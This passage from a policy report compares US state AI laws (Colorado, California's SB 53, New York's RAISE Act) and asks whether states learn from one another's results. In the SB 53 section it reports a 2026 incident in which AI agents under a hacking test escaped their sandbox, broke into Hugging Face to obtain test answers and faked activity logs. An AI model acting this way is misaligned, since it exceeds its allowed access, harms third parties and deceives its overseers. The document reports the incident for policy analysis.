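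A New York State Assembly bill is more closely connected to the city's law. *NY A09315* (2024) would have barred employers from using a hiring tool without an impact assessment in the past year. It kept the city's annual cycle and notices to candidates, and provided remedies for violations. Stronger remedies are a reasonable response to weak compliance, but a legislator who distrusted employers might have wanted them anyway. The bill had one sponsor and two committees approved it, but it did not become law.

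Legislators could have read both evaluations before Colorado replaced its act in May 2026. The new act relies partly on telling people when a company uses an automated tool, a duty that only 13 of 391 employers had visibly met in New York. Colorado's notices may work better if companies there have less freedom than New York employers to decide whether the duty applies to them.

### What SB 53 has revealed so far

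SB 53 is unusual because its supporters intended it to produce evidence for later laws. Singer and colleagues describe its approach as "trust but verify," meaning that companies choose and disclose their own safety practices and the state checks what they say. The approach comes from California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI.

Incident reporting is one source of evidence. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information.

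SB 53 will have been in force for a full year before the public gets any official summary of incidents. Even then, a low number could mean that little went wrong, that companies failed to report them, or that the law's definition excluded most incidents.

An incident in July 2026 showed the limits of that definition. During an OpenAI test of how well its AI agents could hack, the agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that August, quotes a report of 17,600 hacking actions in about four days.

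At the hearing, a senior official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

SB 53 covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

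In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought it was unclear whether the OpenAI incident met these conditions. The test was meant to measure hacking, so any deception by the agents might have counted. But in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after the state had given its answer, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the case for deception much stronger, but it remains unclear whether the incident showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

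The public learned most of this because Hugging Face and OpenAI voluntarily announced the breach and OpenAI let outside investigators study it. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

The safety frameworks that companies must publish have been more useful to outsiders. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's framework with the company's release of a new coding model and accused it of skipping safeguards the framework required, which OpenAI disputed (Fortune, 2026). In September the same group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). These are accusations, not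 findings by a court or regulator, but the group could not have made them in this form without a published framework.

California has since changed course. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

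This sequence is fairly good evidence of learning from results. SB 53 had been in force for about seven months when a serious incident occurred that it did not cover, and officials responded by planning stricter rules. But political pressure was also intense, and Newsom might have acted after such an incident even without SB 53.

California was learning from its own law, which isn't diffusion. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, according to Arnold and Llerena, so they adopted the same gap. New York finished its amendments in March and could not have known about the incident. Its reporting duties don't begin until January 2027, and if legislators correct the definition before then, they will have learned from a result in another state.

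### Stories and expert information

Legislators may also ignore results that do exist. Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what gets legislators' attention in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. Working with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, they emailed 7,355 state legislators and randomly assigned each to receive a story about AI, expert information, or a more basic control message. They measured interest by whether legislators followed links to further material or signed up for a webinar.

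Both the story and the expert information attracted more interest than the basic message. The story did at least as well as the expert information, even on a technical subject where one might expect expertise to have an advantage.

The experiment shows that legislators respond to information about AI but not that they prefer stories when they write laws, because clicking on a link takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything. The expert information was also about AI in general, since there were hardly any results of AI laws to send. A closer test would offer legislators an evaluation like Wright and colleagues' study and then see whether their bills changed. Hjort and colleagues did something similar with the Brazilian mayors, some of whom changed their policies.

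The result may help explain California's reaction in 2026, because a dramatic failure is likely to reach more legislators than a slow one, even if the slow one affects more people. The escaped agents provided evidence about SB 53 and also made a memorable story. The finding that 18 of 391 employers had posted audits made much less of an impression.

### Committees and study bills

Thirty-one states have AI committees whose job includes gathering information. *Regulating AI* analyses the reports that committees in 18 of these states had published. The reports discussed AI's benefits more than its risks, and often covered the risks briefly and in general terms. The analysis compares the reports with academic research on AI's harms, but does not test whether the committees examined how other states' laws had worked.

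In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) identified 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills and sorted them by purpose, using a language model with human checks. About 62% would regulate AI, while one in four would only set up a task force, study or report. A count of AI bills therefore exaggerates how many states are trying rules whose effects other states could observe.

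Legislatures have good reason to study AI before regulating it. A committee can bring in experts and hear from people a law would affect. States with committees have also been more likely to pass consumer protection laws, which suggests that committees don't exist mainly to prevent legislation. Waiting can also help if another state will soon have results. A legislature that set up a year-long study in early 2026 might have seen SB 53's weakness before copying its definition of an incident.

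But a study can also let legislators appear active while they avoid a fight with companies or voters. Committees also had few results from other places to learn from, because until 2026 New York City's Local Law 144 was almost the only AI law with published results. Colorado's task force reviewed an act that had not yet taken effect, so it could collect objections and suggestions but no data on how the act worked.

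A committee's instructions can help distinguish study from delay. A legislature that wants to learn would name the laws to examine, set a deadline and assign staff to the committee. If it then let the report lapse without a hearing, delay would be the more likely explanation. Langehennig and Roney's category does not separate study from delay, so their figure of one in four measures neither.

In *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, Langehennig (2025) compared AI bills in 43 states during 2023 and 2024. The counts broadly fit the earlier pattern in which well-staffed governments act before there is much evidence to study. California, New York and Massachusetts, whose legislatures are among the best staffed and paid, had many bills, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho had one each. Exceptions included Virginia, which ranked 33rd for legislative capacity but fifth for AI bills,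 and Texas, which ranked 24th for capacity and seventh for bills.

### Why states may produce too little evidence

Tyler and Gerken argue that states have weak reasons to experiment. Susan Rose-Ackerman made the same argument in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), reasoning that politicians want to keep their jobs and voters may punish them if a new policy fails.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly a state can be tempted to wait for another to go first. Ten states are considering a law that has a 50% chance of working. Each state that adopts it gains 10 if it works and loses 6 if it fails.

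- A state that tries the law can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2.
- A state that waits for another's result, and copies only a success, can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5.

A state is better off trying the law than if no state tries it, but it does better still by waiting if another state will try it. Suppose each of ten states has to decide once, without knowing what the others will do. If they all think alike, trying and waiting are equally attractive when each state tries the law with a probability of about 5.5%. The chance that no state tries it is then about 57%, even though a single trial would be worth 47 to the ten states together (2 to the state that tries it and 5 to each of the other nine). With only two states, the chance of no trial would be 36%, so having more states can make a trial less likely.

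States can decide again the following year, so waiting may only delay a trial of the law. The example also leaves out the rewards that going first can bring, such as national attention for a governor or a chance to set the standard others will follow.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems*, by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad (2015), models how states choose which policies to try. In the model, states have different preferences but would benefit from trying similar policies, because each could then use the others' results. When states decide separately, however, each picks a policy that its neighbours will find less suitable, to give them a reason to run their own experiments instead of relying on its results. The states end up with policies that are too different for them to learn much from one another.

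Callander and Harstad's remedy is to let states experiment first and then have the central government choose a common policy. States compete to have their policy chosen, which gives them a reason to try something others would accept. Singer and colleagues see a similar role for California, whose experience could inform a federal law. For this to work, Congress would have to wait until the state laws had produced results.

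AI laws fit these theories only in part. Legislators have been willing to propose laws, and Colorado and California both accepted the political risk of going first. Drafts from companies and advocacy groups make bills easy to introduce. Governments have been more reluctant later, when companies would have to comply. Colorado delayed its act and then repealed it, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. Governments have written many bills and laws but tested few in practice, as one would expect if the burdens of an experiment fall mostly after the vote.

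California, New York and Illinois chose the same definition of an incident in their frontier AI laws, which does not match Callander and Harstad's prediction that states will choose policies too far apart. The shared definition will make the states' reports easy to compare, but it also means that they are testing only one definition. If one state had required reports of any unauthorised access by an AI system, the OpenAI incident would have shown whether a broader duty gave officials useful information or just more paperwork.

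The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, notes that from 2028 Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which SB 53 does not. Other states will be able to learn from what the audits uncover only if they wait for the results before legislating.

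## Did other states learn from Colorado's AI Act?

Some states probably learned from Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but they could only learn about politics and drafting, because nobody ever had to comply with it. About ten states considered similar bills in early 2025, while Colorado was still trying to repair its own law. None became law that year in Colorado's form. Virginia's governor vetoed one, a Texas legislator replaced his with a far narrower version, and Connecticut passed a different law in 2026. Business opposition explains most of these outcomes at least as well as learning does, and federal pressure came too late to explain the first retreats.

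### A joint project with Connecticut

Colorado's act and Connecticut's SB 2 were similar by design. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic leader of Colorado's senate, worked closely with Connecticut's James Maroney on identical bills. They wanted to offer a framework that other states or the federal government could use.

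The plan failed in Connecticut first. As Colorado's bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto SB 2. Rodriguez then had to either drop his bill or make Colorado the only state with such a law. Governor Jared Polis's administration was among those urging him to set up a task force instead, but he went ahead with the bill. Colorado's legislators passed it despite the clear political warning from Connecticut, by 28 to 7 in the senate and 41 to 22 in the house.

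When Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024, he warned in a letter of a "complex compliance regime" and, as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported, of a patchwork of state rules that could hold back innovation and competition. He had earlier told reporters that the distant start date left "ample time for any improvements".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged Governor Polis to veto the bill, and the Colorado Technology Association called the process "rushed". But Workday congratulated Polis and hoped other states would align with the law. Some critics thought the bill was too weak. The attorney general's office testified that it had too few safeguards, and Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology called its enforcement provisions "very weak", though he thought the bill was about as good as he could hope for.

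### Attempts to repair the act

Less than a month after the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised to revise the act. They planned to limit it to the riskiest systems, to focus on developers rather than small companies using other firms' software, and to replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. They were also open to delaying the act so that it would match other states' laws. Legislators preparing bills for 2025 in other states could therefore have known that even the act's sponsor wanted to change it.

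The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, whose 26 members included legislators, industry representatives, consumer advocates and academics, spent the next months looking for a compromise and held its last discussion on 31 January 2025. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the proposed changes by how much agreement they had. Members appeared to agree on only a handful of relatively minor changes. They thought that with more time they could agree on others, such as a clearer list of consequential decisions.

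They disagreed firmly about most of the provisions that determined how demanding the act would be:

- what counted as a "substantial factor" in a decision, and so which systems the act covered
- whether developers and deployers should have a duty of care to prevent discrimination
- whether to keep the exemption from some duties for deployers with fewer than 50 employees
- whether companies should get a chance to correct violations before the state took action
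- how consumers could appeal, and what companies could withhold as trade secrets.

The task force made no substantive recommendations on these points. Its report showed legislators in other states which provisions would be contested, but was little help in drafting them. It also contained little about the results of such laws. The agenda listed a talk on AI legislation in other states, but no session on New York City's hiring law, the one comparable law with published findings.

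Attempts to amend the act and, at the last minute, to postpone it failed in the spring of 2025, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Polis then added the act to the agenda of an August special session, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. Rodriguez proposed a narrower bill that relied on disclosure. The technology trade association CTA told him the bill was "not a workable solution" and asked for a delay until at least 2027.

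On Sunday, 24 August, the sponsors thought they had a deal. The Alamosa Citizen reports that the deal would have simplified the disclosures further, let people correct information about themselves, and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. By Monday morning it was collapsing, mainly over liability for discrimination, according to The Colorado Sun.

Rodriguez told the senate, "It became impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone." Brianna Titone, a Democratic representative who had co-sponsored the bill, said of the large technology companies, "They don't want to be responsible." The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, replied that the deal "fell short" and that Colorado could now write clearer rules.

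In the end, the legislature changed only the start date, from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The house passed the delay by 48 to 14, and Democrats cast all but two of the votes against it. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) notes that Polis, who signed the delay on 28 August, worried about the act's cost to state and local governments as well as companies.

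### The lawsuit and the replacement

In March 2026 a working group led by the governor's office drafted a replacement for the act. According to the law firm Cooley, the draft removed the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with requirements for formal risk-management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and reports of incidents to the attorney general.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a few weeks later, on 9 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company objected that the 2024 act banned unequal treatment but exempted discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports its argument that the act violated the constitutional guarantee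 of equal protection by requiring developers to discriminate.

Three days later a magistrate judge approved an agreement between the parties to suspend enforcement. The state gave up little by agreeing, since it was about to replace the act.

Rodriguez sponsored the replacement, SB 26-189, and Titone co-sponsored it. Legislators introduced it on 1 May, the senate passed it on 7 May and the house on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), a record of the committee hearing on 5 May, shows that the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association supported the bill. Consumer Reports, a union and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. None of the listed witnesses opposed it outright.

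The table compares the main provisions of the 2024 act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessments and annual reviews | Deployers | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination risks to the attorney general | Required | Dropped |
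| Information from developers to deployers | Detailed, including discrimination risks | Kept in shorter form: uses, data categories, known limits and risks |
| Notice that a company uses an automated tool | Required | Kept; a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Required | Kept; due within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Kept |
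| Human review of an adverse decision | Through an appeal | Kept, where "commercially reasonable" |
| Time to correct a violation before enforcement | No guaranteed period | Added: usually 60 days, until 2030 |
| Contracts that shift liability for one's own discrimination | No rule | Added: such clauses are void |

The new act reduced companies' duties much more than the range of tools covered. A tool is covered if its output is more than a minimal factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome. An employer that gives a software score 30% of the weight in hiring would probably still have to tell applicants about it, but would no longer have to check whether the software disadvantaged women or older people. State anti-discrimination law still applies if the software discriminates, and the act requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer.

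One change in the new act looks like a drafting lesson learned from earlier bills. Consumer groups had complained that the "human review" in those bills was token. The new act addresses this by requiring a trained reviewer who has the authority to overrule the decision, considers the primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output".

Colorado also seems to have borrowed from California. California's privacy regulations, finalised in 2025, define automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal information and "uses computation" to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Colorado's definition opens in almost the same way but is much broader, also covering technology that only helps a person decide. Colorado's drafters apparently adopted some of California's wording but rejected its narrower scope.

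### The attorney general's rules

The new act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) set out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to the 6 October draft. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. At the public hearing on 26 October, EPIC, a privacy group, argued for stronger rules. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

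The duties could take effect on that date before the state can enforce them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) extends the suspension to any replacement passed in the same legislative session. xAI has 28 days after final rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general may not pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the final rules were adopted on 31 December, xAI could wait until 28 January to file. Violations up to 11 February would then be exempt even if the court ruled the same day, and the court could take months to rule.

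Enforcement may be modest after that too. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the budget year ending in June 2027, assuming the work would require two-fifths of one full-time employee. The duties begin halfway through that year, so the budget may grow. But auditors had already found New York City's enforcement ineffective, and legislators who had studied that case might have provided more. The attorney general must report on enforcement every January from 2028, which will give other states their first official figures.

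### What happened to similar bills

Most bills fail, so the failure of ten bills similar to Colorado's may need no special explanation. About 15% of the earlier state AI bills that Parinandi and colleagues studied became law. If each of the ten bills independently had the same chance, the probability that all would fail is 0.85^10, or about 20%. The 15% includes bills to create study committees, which are easier to pass than broad duties for private companies, so the true probability was probably higher than 20%. In 2025, bills in New Mexico, Nebraska and Maryland failed with little attention outside their states. The bills that went further, or changed most, offer better evidence.

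Virginia came close to becoming the second state with a law like Colorado's when HB 2094 narrowly passed both chambers in February 2025. The bill would have required companies that make or use high-risk AI systems in areas such as hiring, lending and housing to guard against algorithmic discrimination (Levi and Ridgway, 2025, *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions About the Future*). According to the IAPP, companies using these systems could have met their duties by following certain industry-supported frameworks.

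Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025) notes that observers considered Virginia's bill friendlier to business than Colorado's act. Its drafters may therefore have learned something from the objections in Colorado, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, still vetoed it on 24 March.

Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* quotes Youngkin's objection to "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework". The National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) reports his concern for start-ups and small businesses, and an estimate that AI developers would face nearly $30 million in compliance costs. These reasons concern Virginia's economy and rest on a forecast, since no measured costs were available from Colorado.

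In Texas, Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione filed HB 1709 in December 2024. Like Colorado's act, it would have required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. He filed HB 149 in its place in March 2025, ten days before Youngkin's veto in Virginia, so he cannot have been reacting to the veto.

HB 149 became law that June and took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse outcome for one group is not enough to prove intent. If a hiring tool rejected qualified women twice as often as qualified men, the state would have to show that somebody meant this to happen. HB 1709 would instead have required the employer to look for such a problem and try to limit it.

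The Texas law has been in force for most of a year and could in principle produce results for other states to study. But it requires so little routine paperwork from private companies that outsiders may find it hard to tell whether anyone has changed their behaviour.

In Connecticut, Maroney revised SB 2 and tried again in 2025. The senate passed it in May, but the house never voted on it. The state did pass an AI law, the CART Act, in 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that its first duties took effect on 1 October. Under one of them, employers who give the advance notice of layoffs required by federal law must also disclose whether AI played a part. Neither of Colorado's acts contains this duty, so on this point Connecticut departed from the text it had once shared with Colorado.

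Utah's legislators, by contrast, could watch their own law in operation. The state's AI disclosure law took effect in May 2024, and they narrowed it in 2025 after what Cooley calls early implementation concerns. The state had enforced the law very little, so they too may have been responding to complaints rather than to measured effects.

### Three explanations

The bills could have failed or shrunk because legislators learned from Colorado, because industry won separate fights, or because legislators feared the federal government. Each explanation implies a different pattern in when bills fail or shrink and which provisions disappear first.

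| Explanation | Expected timing | Provisions most at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from Colorado | After its problems became public in mid-2024, and more often after the delay of August 2025 | Those that divided Colorado's task force, such as the duty of care |
| Industry opposition | At decisive moments in each state's own session, whatever was happening in Colorado | Those that cost companies most, such as impact assessments |
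| Federal pressure | After May 2025, and especially after December 2025 | Duties to prevent discrimination, more than disclosure |

The timing of events in Virginia and Texas is consistent with learning. By March 2025 legislators and governors could have read Polis's letter and the task force's list of disputes. The Texas bill also lost its duty of care and impact assessments, which were among the main provisions disputed in Colorado. Legislators in both states belonged to the multistate group in which Maroney was active, so they could easily have heard about Colorado's difficulties.

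None of this shows that officials in other states acted on what they heard. The duty of care was controversial in Colorado and expensive for companies, so a legislator who removed it might have been learning from Colorado or merely giving in to companies. Youngkin's reported reasons do not mention Colorado. It would be much better evidence if legislators had cited the task force's report in a committee memo to justify an amendment, or if a legislator had dropped a provision that caused trouble in Colorado but that local companies did not mind.

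Connecticut's first failure also shows that a governor could oppose an AI bill without Colorado's example. Lamont threatened his veto before Colorado's act had passed. Polis, a Democrat, and Youngkin, a Republican, later made similar complaints about burdens on business. They may have reached the same view independently, or heard the same arguments from the same companies and trade groups.

The best direct evidence is for industry opposition, though most of it comes from Colorado. Trade groups opposed the act in 2024 and rejected the compromise in August 2025. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* credits business and technology leaders with defeating the deal. Most of the duties removed in 2026 were ones that companies had called too costly. Virginia's governor adopted the same cost argument.

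Even so, industry opposition did not stop Colorado's legislature from passing an AI bill in 2024 or Virginia's from doing so in 2025, and Colorado's 2026 act kept provisions for explanations, corrections and human review that companies would have preferred to avoid. Learning and lobbying can also work together. A lobbyist's best argument against a similar bill in another state was that Colorado's own governor wanted the law changed. If this persuaded legislators, they learned politically from Colorado, though lobbyists with an interest in the outcome had chosen the lesson.

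Colorado's own reversal is informative because the same party controlled the state throughout and the same senator sponsored both acts. In Adam's simulations, reversals were a sign that states were watching each other. But Colorado had no other state's results to watch, and it spent two years bargaining with the companies it planned to regulate. Its legislators learned which version could pass with support from both sides, but not which version would reduce discrimination.

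Federal pressure can't explain the first retreats. In May 2025, about two months after Youngkin's veto and the new Texas bill, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit sees Youngkin's veto as consistent with the Trump administration's opposition to regulation. That is plausible, but Youngkin, a Republican, may have agreed with the administration rather than yielded to it.

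The pressure became more direct on 11 December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that singled out Colorado's act. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. Barnes & Thornburg links the department's intervention in the xAI case to this policy. Colorado's working-group draft came about three months after the order and removed the anti-discrimination duty that the order had attacked. Holland & Knight (2026) describes the replacement as following months of legal and political pressure.

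However, Colorado was already moving in this direction. The failed deal of August 2025 was based on disclosure, correction of personal data and shared liability, and all three ended up in the 2026 act. Polis did not need much persuading either, as he had publicly supported the proposed ten-year ban, according to EPIC. The order and the lawsuit probably made the old act harder to defend and may have helped the new one pass so quickly, but legislators also had a 30 June deadline and a session about to end.

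States kept passing AI laws after the executive order. New York finished its RAISE Act amendments in March 2026, and Illinois passed its frontier law that summer. But those laws deal with catastrophic risks rather than discrimination, so the order may still have discouraged states from attempting laws like Colorado's first one. To test that, researchers would need to compare how many such bills legislators introduced in 2025 and 2026, and check whether any drop was smaller in states with little federal broadband money at stake.

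## Why did New York's RAISE Act end up close to California's SB 53?

The two laws are similar mainly because Governor Kathy Hochul wanted California's text. In December 2025 she proposed replacing the entire bill that New York's legislature had passed with SB 53's wording. The sponsors then won back a few stricter provisions. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so there were no results to study. California's drafters had more evidence, but it mostly concerned the dangers of AI rather than the effects of AI laws.

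### California's second attempt

California first tried to regulate frontier models with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of his later bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and assess its risks before release, subject to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee developers.

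Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed in his message that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked a group of experts to provide one. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

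According to the committee's analysis, the experts used empirical research, historical case studies and modelling. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, quotes their conclusion that evidence had grown since the draft that AI models could help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that people could lose control of the models. Some of the evidence came from the AI companies' own reports. This strengthened the case for compulsory disclosure, because the state otherwise depended on what companies chose to publish. The case studies may have held lessons from older kinds of regulation, but the experts had no established frontier AI law whose results they could study.

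Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, five months before the final report. An early version did little more than declare an intention to legislate, possibly using the group's findings, according to LegiPlex (2025), a database of bills. By 8 July, three weeks after the report came out, the bill contained detailed duties for developers. This sequence is better evidence that the report influenced SB 53 than resemblance alone would be, although the report did not endorse any particular bill.

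Wiener also learned a political lesson from the veto. In SB 53, he left out the ban, the shutdown requirement and the new board, and relied on transparency instead.

### Sources of SB 53's provisions

Three parts of SB 53 follow the experts' recommendations, according to Wiener's office: publishing safety plans and risk evaluations, reporting serious incidents, and protecting employees who reveal dangers. The experts also recommended third-party assessments. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed doing this through annual audits, starting in 2030 so that there would be enough qualified auditors. The final law does not require audits, but a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and summarise how far they were involved in assessing a new model.

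Much of the rest requires what leading companies already did. The law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), say that major developers had already voluntarily established safety frameworks. Wiener's office says that SB 53 "codifies" such commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer can even meet the law's reporting duty for new models with a system card, the document that companies often publish with a new model. But a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework, because the state can fine it for breaking its own rules or making misleading statements about them.

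SB 53 also resembles the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code asks developers of the most advanced models to write a safety framework and report serious incidents. Wiener's office pointed out that companies in the EU disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, whereas California requires less detail but makes companies publish their plans. His office also called SB 53's requirement to report dangerous deception by AI systems a "world-first". The similarities are weak evidence that California borrowed from the EU, since both could have drawn on companies' own frameworks.

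### Changes before the final vote

Legislators amended SB 53 several more times between early July and the final vote in September. The table compares the committee's summary of the 8 July version with the final law. A model's weights, mentioned in the second row, are the numbers set during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Provision | 8 July 2025 | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
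| Safety plans | Describe measures "in specific detail" | Describe how the company "approaches" them |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Deception of the developer, outside a test designed to provoke it | Always reportable | Reportable only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe |
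| Assessments of risks from models used inside the company | Published | Summarised confidentially for the state |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Any that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Only those that also have annual revenue above $500 million |
| Number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Most of these changes made the bill easier on companies, although the last made it stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in a later analysis that Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups would oppose it unless it was amended. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, writes that OpenAI and other large technology companies helped weaken the bill.

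New York later copied SB 53's final text, so companies that had won concessions in California did not have to win them again in New York. The new condition on deception also made it harder to argue that OpenAI should have reported its escaped agents in 2026.

### The bill New York passed

New York's sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, began with a bill that drew partly on SB 1047, California's failed bill. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that parts of the RAISE Act mirrored SB 1047, but that it was designed to avoid discouraging start-ups and academic researchers. The clearest similarity was the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The sponsors seem to have learned from the criticism of SB 1047 without accepting that its central ban was a mistake.

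According to MultiState, Bores wanted AI companies to have a safety plan, let a third party review it, protect employees who raised concerns, and disclose major incidents. Legislators removed the third-party review and the employee protections before they passed the bill. Bores's office thought New York labour law already covered most of the employee protections. The text that passed in June 2025 contained neither provision, so Hochul was not responsible for removing them, although Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes both removals to the later amendments.

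*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that both houses had passed the bill by 12 June 2025. California's experts published their final report five days later, but the New York sponsors had similar evidence. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, they cited OpenAI's warning that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat.

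The June bill defined incidents more broadly than SB 53 later did. A developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its safety controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event showed an increased risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. This applied even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI's escaped agents might well have qualified, though the company could have disputed that the breach made harm on that scale more likely.

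### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul did not act on the bill for six months. In the second week of December, she sent the sponsors proposed changes that crossed out the bill's entire text. The journalist Issie Lapowsky first reported this on the news site Transformer, citing two sources who had reviewed the document, and reporters elsewhere soon confirmed it. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), based on a copy of the proposal, says the changes closely mirrored California's law.

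The proposal removed the ban on unsafe models, adopted California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and capped fines at $1 million. It also dropped a provision on knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The sponsors had included it partly to cover companies such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reportedly trained models this way.

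At first neither Governor Hochul nor legislative leaders would give way. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports that her office presented the rewrite as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and that a veto looked likely unless she gave way. But on 19 December she signed the original bill after legislative leaders agreed to replace most of it through a chapter amendment.

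The sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a new oversight office. They lost the ban, the coverage of distilled models and the test based on how much a company spends on computing. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) quotes Bores saying that the deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

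The next table compares the June bill, from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with SB 53 and the amended text in New York State Senate (2026).

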